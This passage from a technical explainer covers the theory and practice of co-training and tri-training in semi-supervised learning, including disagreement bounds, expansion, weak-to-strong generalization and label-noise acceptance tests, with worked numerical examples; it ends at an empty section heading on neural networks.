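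Blum and Mitchell first call independence a somewhat plausible starting point for web pages, but then remark that their theorem shows why it is "not really so plausible after all". If the assumption held, the unlabelled pages alone would determine how the pages divide into classes, though not which class is which. But most collections can be sensibly divided in more than one way. Suppose half the pages are in French and half in English, and the text of links to a page is mostly in that page's language. Sorting by language then gives a fifth pair of rules that nearly always agree. Conditional independence excludes this pair, along with any other property besides the class that can be detected in both views.

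### Disagreement as a measure of error

If views are independent, the rate at which two rules disagree also limits how often each of them is wrong. Take a yes-or-no question and two rules with error rates a and b, and assume for now that each rule has the same error rate in both classes. The rules disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens at the rate

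a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b(1 − 2a).

When a is below one half, the last term can't be negative, so the disagreement rate is at least a. When b is also below one half, the same argument with the rules swapped shows that the disagreement rate is at least b. For example, with error rates of 10% and 20%, the rules disagree on 10% + 20% × 0.8 = 26% of examples. Someone who observes this disagreement rate can conclude, without any labels, that neither rule's error rate exceeds 26%.

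If a rule's error rate differs between the classes, the argument applies to each class separately, and then to the average. Both rules must be better than chance within each class. Two rules that always answer "not a course page" never disagree and have an overall error of only 22%, but they are wrong on every course page. Reversed rules also fail this condition, since rules with error rates of 90% and 80% disagree on 26% of examples, just as rules with error rates of 10% and 20% do.

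Without assuming independence, the disagreement is a + b − 2w, where w is the share of examples on which both learners are wrong. Independence makes w equal to ab within each class. If two learners make identical errors, then a, b and w are all equal and the disagreement is zero, whether they are wrong on 1% of examples or on 99%. The next table compares two pairs of learners, each wrong 30% of the time.

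| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | 70% |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 30% |
| Share of shared answers that are right | 84% | 70% |

Judged only by how often they agree, the learners with identical errors look far better than the learners with independent errors, which disagree on 42% of examples. But when the learners with identical errors share an answer, it is no more reliable than one learner's answer alone, and the shared answers of the independent learners are right more often. High disagreement implies a high combined error rate with or without independence, because the sum of the two error rates, a + b, is at least the disagreement rate. Low disagreement is evidence of accuracy only if something limits how often both learners are wrong together.

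### Partial rules and several classes

Dasgupta and colleagues prove a more general bound that covers any number of classes and also partial rules, which may answer "no opinion". Take the unlabelled examples that h₂ assigns to class i and on which h₁ has an opinion. Let s be the share of these that h₁ also assigns to class i, and let e allow for sampling error. The bound requires that

g = s − (1 − s) − 2e

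be positive for every class. If so, then with high probability h₁ is wrong on at most

(1 − s + e)/g

of the examples that truly belong to class i and on which it has an opinion. Suppose the two rules agree on 90% of the examples that h₂ calls course pages, and e is 2%. Then g is 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.76, and h₁ misses at most 0.12/0.76, or about 16%, of the true course pages on which it has an opinion. At an agreement of two thirds or less the bound is 100% or more, so it gives no information.

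The proof starts with the examples that h₂ assigns to class i and that truly belong to it. Because of independence, h₁ errs on these as often as on other members of class i. So the disagreement 1 − s is at least the share of true members among the examples h₂ assigns to class i, multiplied by h₁'s error rate on that class. A short calculation shows that this share is at least g. Dividing the disagreement by g, with the allowance e for sampling, gives the bound. Dasgupta and colleagues use information theory to explain the intuition that if the views are independent given the label, any information the two rules share must have come through the label.

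The sampling error depends on how complicated the rules are. If writing down h₁ and h₂ takes |h₁| and |h₂| bits, there are k classes, n examples meet the description above and δ is the tolerated chance of failure, then

e = √( ((|h₁| + |h₂|) ln 2 + ln(2k/δ)) / 2n ).

For two rules of 100 bits each, two classes and δ = 5%, reaching an e of 2% takes about 179,000 examples for each class. Longer rules need more, but unlabelled examples are easy to collect.

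Allowing rules to abstain makes the bound more useful. For instance, one rule might label all 10,000 examples in a dataset correctly, while another labels only 100 of them, also correctly, and abstains on the rest. If the second rule had to guess on the rest, the two would disagree on about 49.5% of all examples, which is within ordinary sampling variation of 50%. The bound uses only the 100 examples that both rules label, where they always agree. This gives some justification for labelling only examples on which a classifier is confident.

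With more than two classes, agreement still can't determine which group corresponds to which class. If a program sorts names into people, organisations and places, its three groups can be matched to the three classes in six ways, all with the same level of agreement. A small labelled sample can show which matching is right.

Unlike Blum and Mitchell's theorem, this bound gives a program a quantity to optimise, the agreement between two rules. It holds for all pairs of rules at once, so it still applies when the program searches for the pair that agrees most. Collins and Singer had proposed maximising agreement two years earlier without a formal justification, and Dasgupta and colleagues supply one for data with independent views. They concede that this condition is at best approximately true in practice. On the collection of French and English pages, the same search could choose two rules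 that separate the pages by language. The rules would agree on nearly every page, so the bound would put their error close to zero, but the actual error would be 50% if course pages are equally common in both languages.

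## Weaker conditions: partial dependence and expansion

Blum and Mitchell's web pages, which came from four universities, show why independence given the label rarely holds. Suppose two of the departments have the same number of course pages, one numbers its courses in the style "CS 101" and the other in the style "CSE 120", and each puts its university's name on its pages. Half of these course pages then carry the first university's name, but nearly all of those with a link in the "CS 101" style do. The link therefore gives information about the page's text even when we know that the page is a course page. The type of course has the same effect, because a link that mentions a seminar tends to lead to a reading list and one that mentions a laboratory to a list of experiments. The university and the type of course show in both views, as the language does for the French and English pages.

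### Independence between rules

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, argued that real data typically violate the assumption, and proposed a weaker one. Part of the idea is to place the condition on the two rules instead of on the data. If F is a rule for one view, G a rule for the other and Y the true class, then Sarkar and Haffari, in *Inductive Semi-supervised Learning with Applicability to NLP*, write the condition as

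P(F = u | G = v, Y = y) = P(F = u | Y = y).

Independent views always produce independent rules, but dependent views can too. On the web pages above, for example, two rules might be independent if they ignore university names and course codes.

Even this is a strong assumption. Abney showed that it makes the precision of one rule (how often each of its answers is right) determine the precision of the other. Suppose F accepts half of all pages as course pages and is right 90% of the time whichever answer it gives. G accepts 74% of the pages that F accepts and 26% of those that F rejects. If the rules are independent, G must be right on 80% of pages in each class, since no other accuracy fits those figures. We can therefore test independence by predicting G's precision from F's and checking the prediction on a labeled sample of pages.

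Weak dependence allows some deviation. Within one class, let f be the share of examples to which F answers "yes". Let f₁ be the same share among the examples to which G also answers "yes", and f₀ the share among those to which G answers "no". The deviation that Sarkar and Haffari define then equals

d = ½ ( |f₁ − f| + |f₀ − f| ).

The quantity d measures how much rule G's answer changes the probability of rule F's answer given the class, averaged over G's two answers. The rules are weakly dependent if d is below a limit that depends on how often each rule gives its less common answer within the class.

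Under this condition, disagreement still limits error. If F gives each of its two answers more often than F and G disagree, then either F or F with its answers swapped is wrong no more often than F and G disagree. This requirement excludes rules that almost always give the same answer.

We can see how much dependence this permits from the formula for disagreement in the last section, a + b − 2w, where a and b are the error rates of F and G and w is the share of examples on which both are wrong. The disagreement is at least a as long as w is at most b/2. In other words, F has to be right on at least half of the examples that G gets wrong. Take two rules that each err on 20% of a class:

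| Share of G's mistakes that F also makes | Disagreement | Does it cover F's 20% error? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 32% | yes |
| 50% (d ≈ 0.19) | 20% | just |
| 75% | 10% | no |

The condition allows accurate rules to be far from independent. Two independent rules that each err on 2% of examples would share 2% of their mistakes, but the bound holds until they share half.

Abney also turned the bound into an algorithm. It starts with a seed rule for each view, then tries adding small rules, such as "a link with the word 'syllabus' leads to a course page", to the second view one at a time. It keeps the addition that gives the lowest estimate of the two error rates, based on how often the views disagree. Then it does the same for the first view, and it stops when no addition helps.

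### Weak dependence between views

Later work uses the same name for a condition on the data. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Co-Training under Weak Dependence via Stream-Based Active Learning*, require that within each class

P(x₁, x₂) ≥ λ P(x₁) P(x₂)

for some λ between 0 and 1. We can picture nature tossing a coin for each example. With probability λ it draws the two views independently, and otherwise it may correlate them in any way at all. If 30% of course pages have the heading "Syllabus", 10% have the link "CS 101" and λ is 0.2, then at least 0.2 × 3% = 0.6% of course pages must have both.

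If two rules disagree on less than a share ε of examples, the pair must lie within 4ε/λ of one of the four pairs that always agree: the truth, the reversed truth, "always yes" or "always no". A disagreement of 1% puts the pair within 4% of one of these when λ is 1, but only within 20% when λ is 0.2.

But Blum and Mitchell's proof no longer works, because it requires the first predictor's mistakes to look like random noise to the second learner. Recall the predictor that mistook 40% of the non-course pages for course pages, all of them with the link "seminar". With λ = 0.2, a fifth of the "seminar" pages have independently drawn text, on which the predictor errs 40% of the time, and it can err on all the others. Then 0.2 × 40% + 80% = 88% of the labels for "seminar" would be wrong. The second learner will therefore still learn the wrong answer for that link, unless the first predictor is accurate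 enough to begin with.

Finding the two linear separators that agree most is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a feasible time, although a program can easily find one separator that fits a set of labelled examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this problem by running one learner per view on a stream of examples and requesting the true label whenever the two disagree. At least one learner must be wrong when they disagree, so each request corrects a mistake. If each learner can make at most M mistakes on any sequence, there are at most 2M requests.

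Once the learners have agreed for long enough, their rules must be close to one of the four pairs. If the rules give both answers often enough, the algorithm outputs them. If they are nearly constant, the algorithm requests labels until it finds an example that both rules get wrong. The number of labels is about M divided by the share of the rarer class, apart from logarithmic factors, and it doesn't grow as the target error falls.

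### Expansion

Weak dependence still requires every heading found on course pages to occur sometimes with every link wording that leads to those pages. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2004) showed that a much weaker condition suffices if the learners are good enough.

They describe each learner by the set of view values that it is sure are positive. Let S₁ be the headings that the first learner is sure belong to course pages, and S₂ the link wordings that the second is sure lead to them. The positive examples are ε-expanding if, for every possible choice of S₁ and S₂,

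Pr(exactly one view is in its set) ≥ ε · min[ Pr(both are), Pr(neither is) ],

with all probabilities taken over positive examples only. The left side counts the examples on which one learner can teach the other. The condition requires a supply of these in proportion to what the learners already know, or to what they still don't know if that is less.

In a small example, four headings and four link wordings form a ring: Syllabus, "CS 101", Handouts, "course page", Readings, "spring term", Assignments, "my class", and back to Syllabus. Each heading occurs only with the two link wordings next to it, which gives eight kinds of course page, assumed to be equally common. Expansion is hardest to satisfy when the confident sets cover one unbroken half of the ring. If those sets contain Syllabus, "CS 101", Handouts and "course page", three kinds of page have both views in the sets, three have neither,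 and two have exactly one. Expansion then requires 2/8 to be at least ε × 3/8, so the ring is expanding with ε = 2/3. It does not satisfy weak dependence, because Syllabus never occurs with "course page".

The two learners start with a single heading. In each round, both train on every page that at least one of them is sure about.

| Round | Sure headings | Sure link wordings | Kinds of page covered |
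|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Syllabus | none | 2 of 8 |
| 1 | Syllabus | "CS 101", "my class" | 4 of 8 |
| 2 | Syllabus, Handouts, Assignments | "CS 101", "my class" | 6 of 8 |
| 3 | Syllabus, Handouts, Assignments | all four | 8 of 8 |

If the views were independent given the label, "Syllabus" would occur with all four link wordings, and the second learner would learn all of them in one round. One round is also enough under weak dependence with a reliable seed. If the second learner trains on pages headed "Syllabus" until it misses only 1% of them, it misses at most 1%/λ of all course pages. These stronger assumptions therefore make further rounds unnecessary. Expansion explains why the original algorithm runs for many rounds, which Blum and Mitchell's theorem did not.

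Balcan and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed is at most of the order of

(1/ε) log(1/e) + 1/(ερ),

where e is the error that the user will accept and ρ is the share of positive examples that the initial sets cover. While the learners are both sure of fewer examples than they are both unsure of, the share on which both are sure grows by a factor of at least 1 + ε/2 per round. After that, the remainder shrinks, halving about every 8/ε rounds.

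A bottleneck makes ε very small. If only one course page in 10,000 connects two equal halves of the data, sets that cover exactly one half give an ε of about 0.0002. The theorem also requires each learner to reach an error of εe/8 in every round. For e = 5%, that is about 0.4% in the ring of eight, but about one in 800,000 with the bottleneck. A less accurate learner could miss the rare page and never reach the other half.

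Two views can be very similar and still expand. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, each view is a list of d numbers, and every number in a positive example falls within a certain range. The second view copies the first except for one randomly chosen number, which is redrawn within its range. Even so, ε shrinks only in proportion to 1/d, because every number gets redrawn over several rounds. Another example divides the data in each view into clusters whose members all have the same label, and connects each cluster to three in the other view. If these connections are random, they expand with high probability.

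Balcan and colleagues call expansion necessary "in some sense". If the learners' current sets don't expand, training may stall because there is no example on which one learner can help the other. But the definition requires every possible pair of sets to expand, and a real run passes through only a few. In a footnote, they concede that co-training might still work if the pairs that fail to expand are rare and unlikely to come up.

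### The price: never confident and wrong

Balcan and colleagues' theorem places a weaker condition on the data than Blum and Mitchell's, but it requires much more of the learners. Blum and Mitchell's theorem could start from a predictor that was right 60% of the time. Balcan and colleagues assume algorithms that can learn from positive examples alone. Each learner must either correctly label an example positive or abstain, so its only errors are positive examples it misses.

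Such algorithms exist for simple classes of rules. For ranges, the learner can take the smallest range that contains all the positive values in its examples. If the true range is 10 to 50 and the positive examples so far lie between 14 and 43, the learner accepts 14 to 43. It misses some positives at the edges, but everything it accepts is positive. Another advantage is that only the positive examples have to expand, since documents about one topic may be closely connected even if the other documents are not.

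Neither naive Bayes nor a language model has such a guarantee. The spam filter's predictions for emails containing "invoice" had 98% confidence, but most of them were wrong.

Balcan and colleagues estimate what happens when some errors get through. Let c be the share of positive examples that the learners accept and o the share of negative ones that they wrongly accept. Suppose the two views contradict each other on a share η of examples, and that both classes expand at the same rate ε. Their heuristic for the next round is

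c′ = c + εc(1 − c) + η(o′ − o),
o′ = o + εo(1 − o) + η(c′ − c),

with both shares capped at 1. With ε = 1, η = 1%, equally common classes and 2% of the positives known at the start, the formulas give this course:

| Round | Positives accepted | Negatives accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 51% |
| 4 | 28% | 0.6% | 64% |
| 6 | 73% | 3% | 85% |
| 8 | 99% | 12% | 94% |
| 10 | 100% | 39% | 80% |
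| 12 | 100% | 86% | 57% |

The errors start later than the correct labels but spread in the same way. Reducing η to 0.1% raises the peak to about 99% and delays the decline by about three rounds, but doesn't prevent it. Balcan and colleagues saw the same qualitative pattern on artificial graphs with noise rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. So co-training with imperfect learners should be stopped at the right moment, but we can't use agreement between the learners to find that moment, because by the end both label almost everything positive.

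This heuristic is pessimistic about algorithms that also collect confident negative labels, as Blum and Mitchell's did, because those labels can limit the spread of false positives. It also assumes that the contradictions are evenly scattered. If they all involve one ambiguous link wording, a program that leaves out that wording avoids most of the damage.

### Connected graphs and insufficient views

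Wang and Zhou point out that earlier theories gave sufficient conditions for co-training to succeed, but no necessary ones. They analyse co-training as a process on a graph and derive a condition that is both sufficient and necessary.

Blum and Mitchell's graph already gives such a condition for a learner that only deduces labels, as in the ring: every connected component must contain a labelled example. This condition doesn't depend on the size of ε. A ring with 800 kinds of page has an ε of only about 0.005, but a single heading still reaches all of them after about 400 rounds. Expansion mainly determines how fast labels spread and how small a learner's error can be and still stop them. For learners that generalise from similar examples, the graph's lines vary in strength, and whether two pages are connected depends on the learner as well as the data.

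Wang and Zhou also address the assumption that each view is sufficient. "Click here" links violate it, and so does the text of a page that contains only a scanned timetable. Wang and Zhou analyze insufficient views and consider this analysis more practical, especially when the two views carry diverse information.

Diversity matters here because the two views may be uninformative on different examples. Suppose 20% of links are uninformative and 10% of pages have no useful text. If these gaps are independent, only 2% of examples lack both kinds of evidence, and two learners that abstain when their own view is uninformative can label the other 98% between them. If every page without useful text also has a "click here" link, neither learner can label that 10%. And if a learner guesses instead of abstaining, the other learner trains on those guesses. A method for insufficient views therefore depends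 on learners abstaining when they lack evidence, which is a milder form of Balcan and colleagues' requirement.

### Students that correct their teachers

More recent theory drops the requirement that the teacher is never confidently wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a student model trained on labels from a weaker teacher, which may be another language model or a few crude rules. Such students often outperform their teachers in two ways. They give right answers where the teacher's label was wrong (pseudolabel correction), and they do well on examples the teacher did not label (coverage expansion).

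Neither effect follows from the theory of random label noise, because the teacher is a fixed rule that gives a document the same wrong label every time. A sufficiently flexible student could copy the teacher. Lang and colleagues describe a teacher that labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and skips the rest. A student that assigns a weight to each word can match these labels using only those two words, but it then repeats every mistake and learns nothing about the other reviews. They instead trained a simple classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a network that represents texts with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. This student improved on the teacher's labels and did reasonably well on the reviews the teacher had skipped.

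The explanation rests on neighbourhoods. The neighbours of a text could be its paraphrases, or texts with a similar representation. For two sets of examples A and B, expansion with factor c means that, for every sufficiently large subset U of B,

P(neighbours of U | A) > c · P(U | B).

To explain correction, let B be the examples of a class that the teacher labels wrongly and A the ones it labels correctly. Suppose there are 1,000 positive reviews, with 200 in B and 800 in A, and c is 1. If a student copies the teacher's mistake on 100 of the reviews in B, the neighbours of those 100 include at least 400 of the reviews in A. A student that gives neighbours the same label gets those 400 wrong too, so it disagrees with the teacher on them. It also disagrees on the 100 wrong labels it didn't copy, which makes at least 500 disagreements. The true rule disagrees with the teacher on only 200 reviews,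 so it fits the teacher's labels better than the student does. In this example, that holds as long as c is above 0.25.

The same argument explains coverage expansion if B is the set of reviews that the teacher skipped. A mistake on a skipped review does not itself raise the training loss, but a student that gives neighbouring reviews the same label also makes mistakes on correctly labelled neighbours, and those do raise the loss.

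Lang and colleagues prove that one of their bounds generalises Blum and Mitchell's theorem. Two pages count as neighbours here if they have the same link wording, so a student that reads only links treats them alike. Under conditional independence, the teacher's mistakes within a class are spread over the link wordings in the same proportions as its correct labels. Any share of the wrongly labelled pages therefore has neighbours among at least the same share of the correctly labelled ones, which gives c = 1. When the teacher mislabels every "seminar" page, those pages have no correctly labelled neighbours, so c is 0 and nothing corrects the student. Lang and colleagues require more than the old theorem in one respect, because they assume that the teacher is right on more than half of the examples it labels in each class. The "handouts" rule missed 77% of course pages and still met Blum and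 Mitchell's 1998 condition.

This argument replaces Balcan and colleagues' requirement that teachers are never wrong with a requirement that students treat neighbours alike. Earlier theories of this type required a student to give all neighbours of an example the same label, but Lang and colleagues require this only on average. If a student gives a random example and a random neighbour different labels 2% of the time, then for at least 80% of examples it disagrees with no more than a tenth of the neighbours. The weaker condition matters for neural networks because many texts have some unusual paraphrase that changes the network's answer.

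Older bounds for this kind of training can't account for a student that surpasses its teacher. Lang and colleagues apply a bound by Fu and colleagues to their review example. If the teacher is wrong on 20% of the reviews it labels, the bound on the student's error on the labeled reviews is 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 64%, and every review the teacher skips counts as an error. A bound by Wei and colleagues for self-training uses expansion, but in this setting it requires the teacher to label at least two thirds of the examples.

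Lang and colleagues prove that a finite sample can, in principle, show whether real data expand. A large dataset has far too many subsets to check them all, but their bounds only need expansion for subsets that correspond to rules the student could learn, which makes the problem manageable. Their experiments, which they describe as limited in scope, found evidence that the condition holds on real data. The check also requires some true labels to separate the teacher's mistakes from its correct labels, so it can't be done with only unlabelled examples and two models that agree.

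## Tri-training: two learners agree and teach a third

Co-training needs two views of every example, but most data come as a single list of features. It also needs a way to tell which of a classifier's labels to trust. *Tri-training* (Zhou and Li, 2005) deals with both problems by adding a third classifier. All three classifiers use the same features. When two of them give an unlabelled example the same label, the example joins the training set of the remaining one with that label.

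### What the extra classifier replaces

Goldman and Zhou had already removed the need for separate views in 2000. Their algorithm trains two classifiers on the same features but with different learning methods, so that the classifiers make different mistakes. Zhou and Li point out that the algorithm only works with methods that divide the examples into groups and give each group one label. A decision tree does this by applying a series of tests to each email, such as whether it contains "invoice" and whether it has an attachment, and giving the same label to all emails with the same results.

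Goldman and Zhou's algorithm also relies on ten-fold cross-validation to decide how to label the unlabelled examples. It splits the labelled data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until it has tested on every part. Zhou and Li object that this takes a long time and gives erratic estimates when there are few labels. With the 12 labelled pages in Blum and Mitchell's experiment, each test would use only one or two.

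Tri-training instead uses agreement between two classifiers as its sign of confidence. This works only if the classifiers tend to err on different examples, since classifiers with identical errors agree on all their mistakes. After training, the program can classify new examples by a majority vote of the three classifiers.

### The algorithm

The program starts with a labelled set L and an unlabelled set U, and works as follows.

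1. Draw three bootstrap samples from L. Each sample has as many examples as L, drawn at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train one classifier on each sample, giving h₁, h₂ and h₃.
3. For h₁, estimate how often h₂ and h₃ are wrong when they agree.
4. Collect the examples in U on which h₂ and h₃ agree, with the label they agree on.
5. If this collection passes an acceptance test, retrain h₁ on L and the collection together. Otherwise leave h₁ as it is.
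6. Do the same for h₂ and h₃, with the other two classifiers as teachers each time.
7. Return all pseudo-labelled examples to U and go back to step 3, until a round changes none of the classifiers.

Tri-training uses bootstrap samples to make the classifiers differ. Each sample omits about 37% of the examples in a large labelled set, and the omitted examples vary between samples. Zhou and Li note that if all three classifiers were identical, h₂ and h₃ would give h₁ the same labels it would have produced itself, and tri-training would become self-training.

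Because of step 7, no pseudo-label is permanent. Tri-training relabels the examples in each round with the latest classifiers, whereas Blum and Mitchell's program kept every label it added. An early mistake can therefore disappear if the classifiers improve enough to stop making it.

### When new labels are worth their errors

The acceptance test comes from Angluin and Laird's bound for learning from labels with random errors. Zhou and Li gather the terms for the number of candidate rules and the chance of failure into a constant c. With m training examples, a noise rate of η and a worst-case error of ε, the bound becomes

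c/ε² = m(1 − 2η)².

Call the right side u. The larger u is, the lower the worst-case error. The next step is to find the noise rate when h₁ trains on L together with a set Lₜ of new labels in round t. If η_L is the share of wrong labels in L and eₜ is the error rate of the two teachers on the examples where they agree, then

ηₜ = (η_L|L| + eₜ|Lₜ|) / |L ∪ Lₜ|,

where the vertical bars stand for the number of examples in a set. Putting this into the formula for u and simplifying gives

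u = (right labels − wrong labels)² / (all labels).

Suppose L contains 100 correct labels, so u is 100. Adding 100 pseudo-labels with an error of 20% makes 180 right labels and 20 wrong ones, which raises u to 160²/200 = 128. If the error is 40%, the same number of pseudo-labels lowers u to 120²/200 = 72, so adding them hurts the classifier. With 1,500 pseudo-labels at 40% error, u returns to 100, and any more raise it further. When the error is 25% or less, even a small number helps. Zhou and Li make the general point that, under certain conditions, enough new labels can compensate for their noise.

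A program that compared u in this round with u in the last one would need to know η_L, which it usually doesn't. Zhou and Li use two simpler conditions:

|Lₜ| > |Lₜ₋₁| and eₜ|Lₜ| < eₜ₋₁|Lₜ₋₁|.

Each round must produce more new labels than the last, but fewer wrong ones. The training set then grows while its noise rate falls, so u rises as long as the noise rate is below one half. If the number of new labels doubles, their error rate has to fall by more than half.

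The second condition can fail because the teachers agree on too many examples. Suppose h₁ trained on 100 pseudo-labels in the last round, when the teachers had an error of 20%, so about 20 labels were wrong. Their error is now 10%, and they agree on 250 examples, of which about 25 have a wrong label. Tri-training then removes labels at random until

s = ⌈eₜ₋₁|Lₜ₋₁|/eₜ − 1⌉

remain, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here s is 20/0.10 − 1 = 199. The program discards 51 labels, and the expected number of wrong ones drops to 19.9, just under the limit.

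Removing labels only makes sense if the remaining set is still larger than the last one. That requires

|Lₜ₋₁| > eₜ/(eₜ₋₁ − eₜ).

In the example, the right side is 1, so the condition holds easily. If the error had fallen only from 20% to 19.8%, the right side would be 99. A classifier that trained on 50 pseudo-labels in the last round would not retrain then, because s would again be only 50.

This rule is stricter than the bound requires. With the same 100 correct labels in L, u was 128 in the previous round. Using all 250 new labels would raise it to 300²/350, or about 257, while using the 199 left after the random cut raises it to about 225. The cut therefore weakens the guarantee, though it is still better than in the previous round.

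The first round has no earlier round to compare with, so the algorithm sets the previous error to 50% and the previous number of labels to the smallest number that satisfies the last condition. If the teachers' estimated error is 10%, that number is 1, and the formula for s allows h₁ only four labels, even if the teachers agree on thousands of examples. If the estimated error is zero, the algorithm accepts every label the teachers agree on. But the error cannot fall any further, so h₁ never retrains after that. Training therefore depends heavily on the error estimate.

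### How the program estimates its teachers' error

Tri-training can't measure the two teachers' errors on unlabelled examples, so it estimates their error rate from the labelled ones. It divides the number of labelled examples that both teachers get wrong by the number on which they agree. If they agree on 80 of 100 labelled examples and are wrong on eight of those, the estimate is 10%. Zhou and Li call this a heuristic that assumes labelled and unlabelled examples have the same distribution.

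That assumption fails for a lender whose unlabelled examples are the applicants it rejected, often for good reason. Two classifiers could agree that a certain kind of applicant will repay, and be right about nearly everyone who got a loan but wrong about many who were rejected. The estimated error would stay low no matter how many of the new labels were wrong.

Even when the two groups are alike, the estimate tends to be too low, because the teachers trained on many of the examples that now test them. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, gives an example the label of the most similar one in its training set, so it is always right about examples it has trained on, apart from duplicates with conflicting labels. Each bootstrap sample omits about 37% of L, so roughly 14% of the labelled examples are missing from both teachers' samples. If the teachers share a wrong answer on 15% of unfamiliar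 examples, they share one on only about 2% of the labelled examples. The estimate will be close to 2%, although more than 15% of the labels they agree on for unfamiliar examples are wrong.

The problem gets worse after a classifier retrains, because its training set then includes all of L. If both teachers are nearest-neighbour classifiers, they make no mistakes on the labelled examples once they have retrained. The error estimate then drops to zero, and every label they share passes the acceptance test. Cross-validation avoids this by testing each classifier on examples it hasn't seen, but it is slow and erratic, and Zhou and Li wanted to get rid of it.

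The bound also assumes that the training examples are a random sample and that their labels are wrong at random. Neither assumption holds here, because examples on which two classifiers agree are easier than average, and shared mistakes tend to occur on examples of the same kind.

The spam filter from earlier shows how tri-training can miss such a mistake. Only two of its labelled emails contained "invoice", both were spam, and the filter called an email spam when its estimate was above 70%. Suppose three filters train on bootstrap samples. A filter whose sample contains only one copy of either email estimates (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%, and lets invoices through. Roughly 60% of samples contain two or more copies in total, and a filter trained on one of these marks invoices as spam. The chance that at least two of the three filters make this mistake is about 65%.

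When they do, they agree that all 40 unlabelled "invoice" emails are spam, and the remaining filter learns this from them. The labelled emails can't expose the error, since the two that contain the word really are spam. In the other 35% of cases, at least two filters consider invoices legitimate and teach that instead. A single filter trained on all the labels would always be wrong, so the bootstrap helps, but only by chance, since no filter has evidence that the others lack.

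### Experiments with three and more classifiers

Zhou and Li tested tri-training on web page classification and on datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. They report that it uses unlabelled data effectively. In some cases, its final vote was more accurate than the vote of three classifiers given the true labels of all the unlabelled examples.

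That last result is surprising, because a pseudo-label can at best equal the true one. Chance may explain some of these cases, and exceptions among the true labels may explain others. For example, an applicant with a steady income and no debts may still default, and a classifier trained to fit this case may get worse at judging similar applicants. Two classifiers that agree would probably label the same applicant "will repay", which is wrong in this case but could help the third classifier judge similar applicants more accurately.

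*A Novel Semi-Supervised Electronic Nose Learning Technique* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2016) applied tri-training to an electronic nose, a set of gas sensors whose readings a program classifies. The program had to distinguish benzene, toluene and formaldehyde, three common indoor pollutants. The paper also tested M-training, which extends tri-training to more classifiers and gives an example a label when enough of the other classifiers vote for it. With four classifiers, two votes from the other three could be enough.

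The data consisted of 528 readings. Three quarters were used for training, half of them labeled and half unlabeled, and the remaining 132 for testing.

| Four classifiers trained on | Accuracy | Correct out of 132 |
|---|---|---|
| the labelled half only | 74.24% | 98 |
| the labelled half, then M-training on the rest | 96.97% | 128 |
| both halves with true labels | 98.48% | 130 |

The pseudo-labels were nearly as useful as true ones, but the set-up was favourable. Jia and colleagues measured each gas at 11 to 21 concentrations, 12 times each, and divided the readings at random. Nearly every test reading must therefore have closely resembled some of the training readings, both labelled and unlabelled. Training also started with about 200 labels for three gases, far more than the 12 labels for web pages.

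M-training did better than tri-training in this comparison, but five or six classifiers did no better than four. Jia and colleagues attribute its advantage to the looser voting rule, which adds more unlabelled readings to the training set. A looser rule also lets in more errors. If teachers make independent errors on 20% of yes-or-no questions, two teachers agree on 68% of examples, and 6% of their shared labels are wrong. With three teachers, at least two always agree, so every example gets a label, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Per 100 unlabelled examples, the formula for u (leaving out L) gives 53 for two teachers and 63 for three. The extra labels outweigh the extra noise in this case, but only if the errors are independent.

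Much of the later work on tri-training tries to remove wrong labels before a classifier learns from them. In *Tri-Training Algorithm for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Density Editing and Cross Entropy Evaluation*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023) argue that the risk is greatest in the early rounds, when the classifiers are weak and their mistakes enter the training set. Their algorithm compares each newly labelled example with its nearest neighbours in the enlarged training set and flags the label if too few of them share it. Neighbours are unreliable evidence where examples are sparse, so the algorithm leaves examples there unlabelled until enough others surround them.

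Such a filter also discards correct labels, so Zhao and colleagues use the noise bound again to decide whether to train on the filtered set. They report better results than standard tri-training on UCI datasets. The filter works best on isolated mistakes. It would not catch the 40 "invoice" emails, because they are one another's neighbours and all have the same label.

### Teaching only where the learner disagrees

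Plain tri-training gives h₁ every label on which h₂ and h₃ agree, including those h₁ would have chosen anyway. Søgaard (2010), in *Simple semi-supervised training of part-of-speech taggers*, used a variant called tri-training with disagreement, which keeps a label only if h₁ currently gives a different answer. The idea is to correct a classifier's weak points without filling its training set with examples it already handles.

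To see what the variant changes, take three classifiers with independent errors of 20% on a yes-or-no question and 1,000 unlabelled examples.

| | New labels for h₁ | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-training | 680 | 40 | 6% |
| Tri-training with disagreement | 160 | 32 | 20% |

The variant leaves out 520 labels that h₁ already predicts, of which 512 are correct and eight are wrong. The remaining set is much smaller, so training is faster, but its noise rate is more than three times as high. h₁ is sometimes right when it disagrees with both teachers. Still, the labels would correct h₁'s predictions on 128 examples and make them wrong on only 32.

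When two learners agree on a label, it is more likely to be correct if there are many possible labels. For example, a part-of-speech tagger marks each word in a text as a noun, a verb or one of dozens of other types, and two taggers whose errors are independent will seldom choose the same wrong tag.

Tri-training with disagreement also behaves differently when all three classifiers make the same mistake. If all three spam filters reject invoices, plain tri-training adds the 40 emails to each training set and strengthens the error. The variant adds none of them, so the error remains but does not get stronger.

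According to Søgaard, most earlier attempts to train taggers on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled text failed. He simplified the task with stacked learning, which uses one model's output as an input to another. This turned tagging into an ordinary classification problem, to which tri-training with disagreement applies directly. On text from the *Wall Street Journal*, the method reduced the error of an existing tagger, SVMTool, by a relative 4.2%. For a tagger that is wrong on 3% of words, that would mean about one fewer mistake in every 800 words.

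### Tri-training with neural networks

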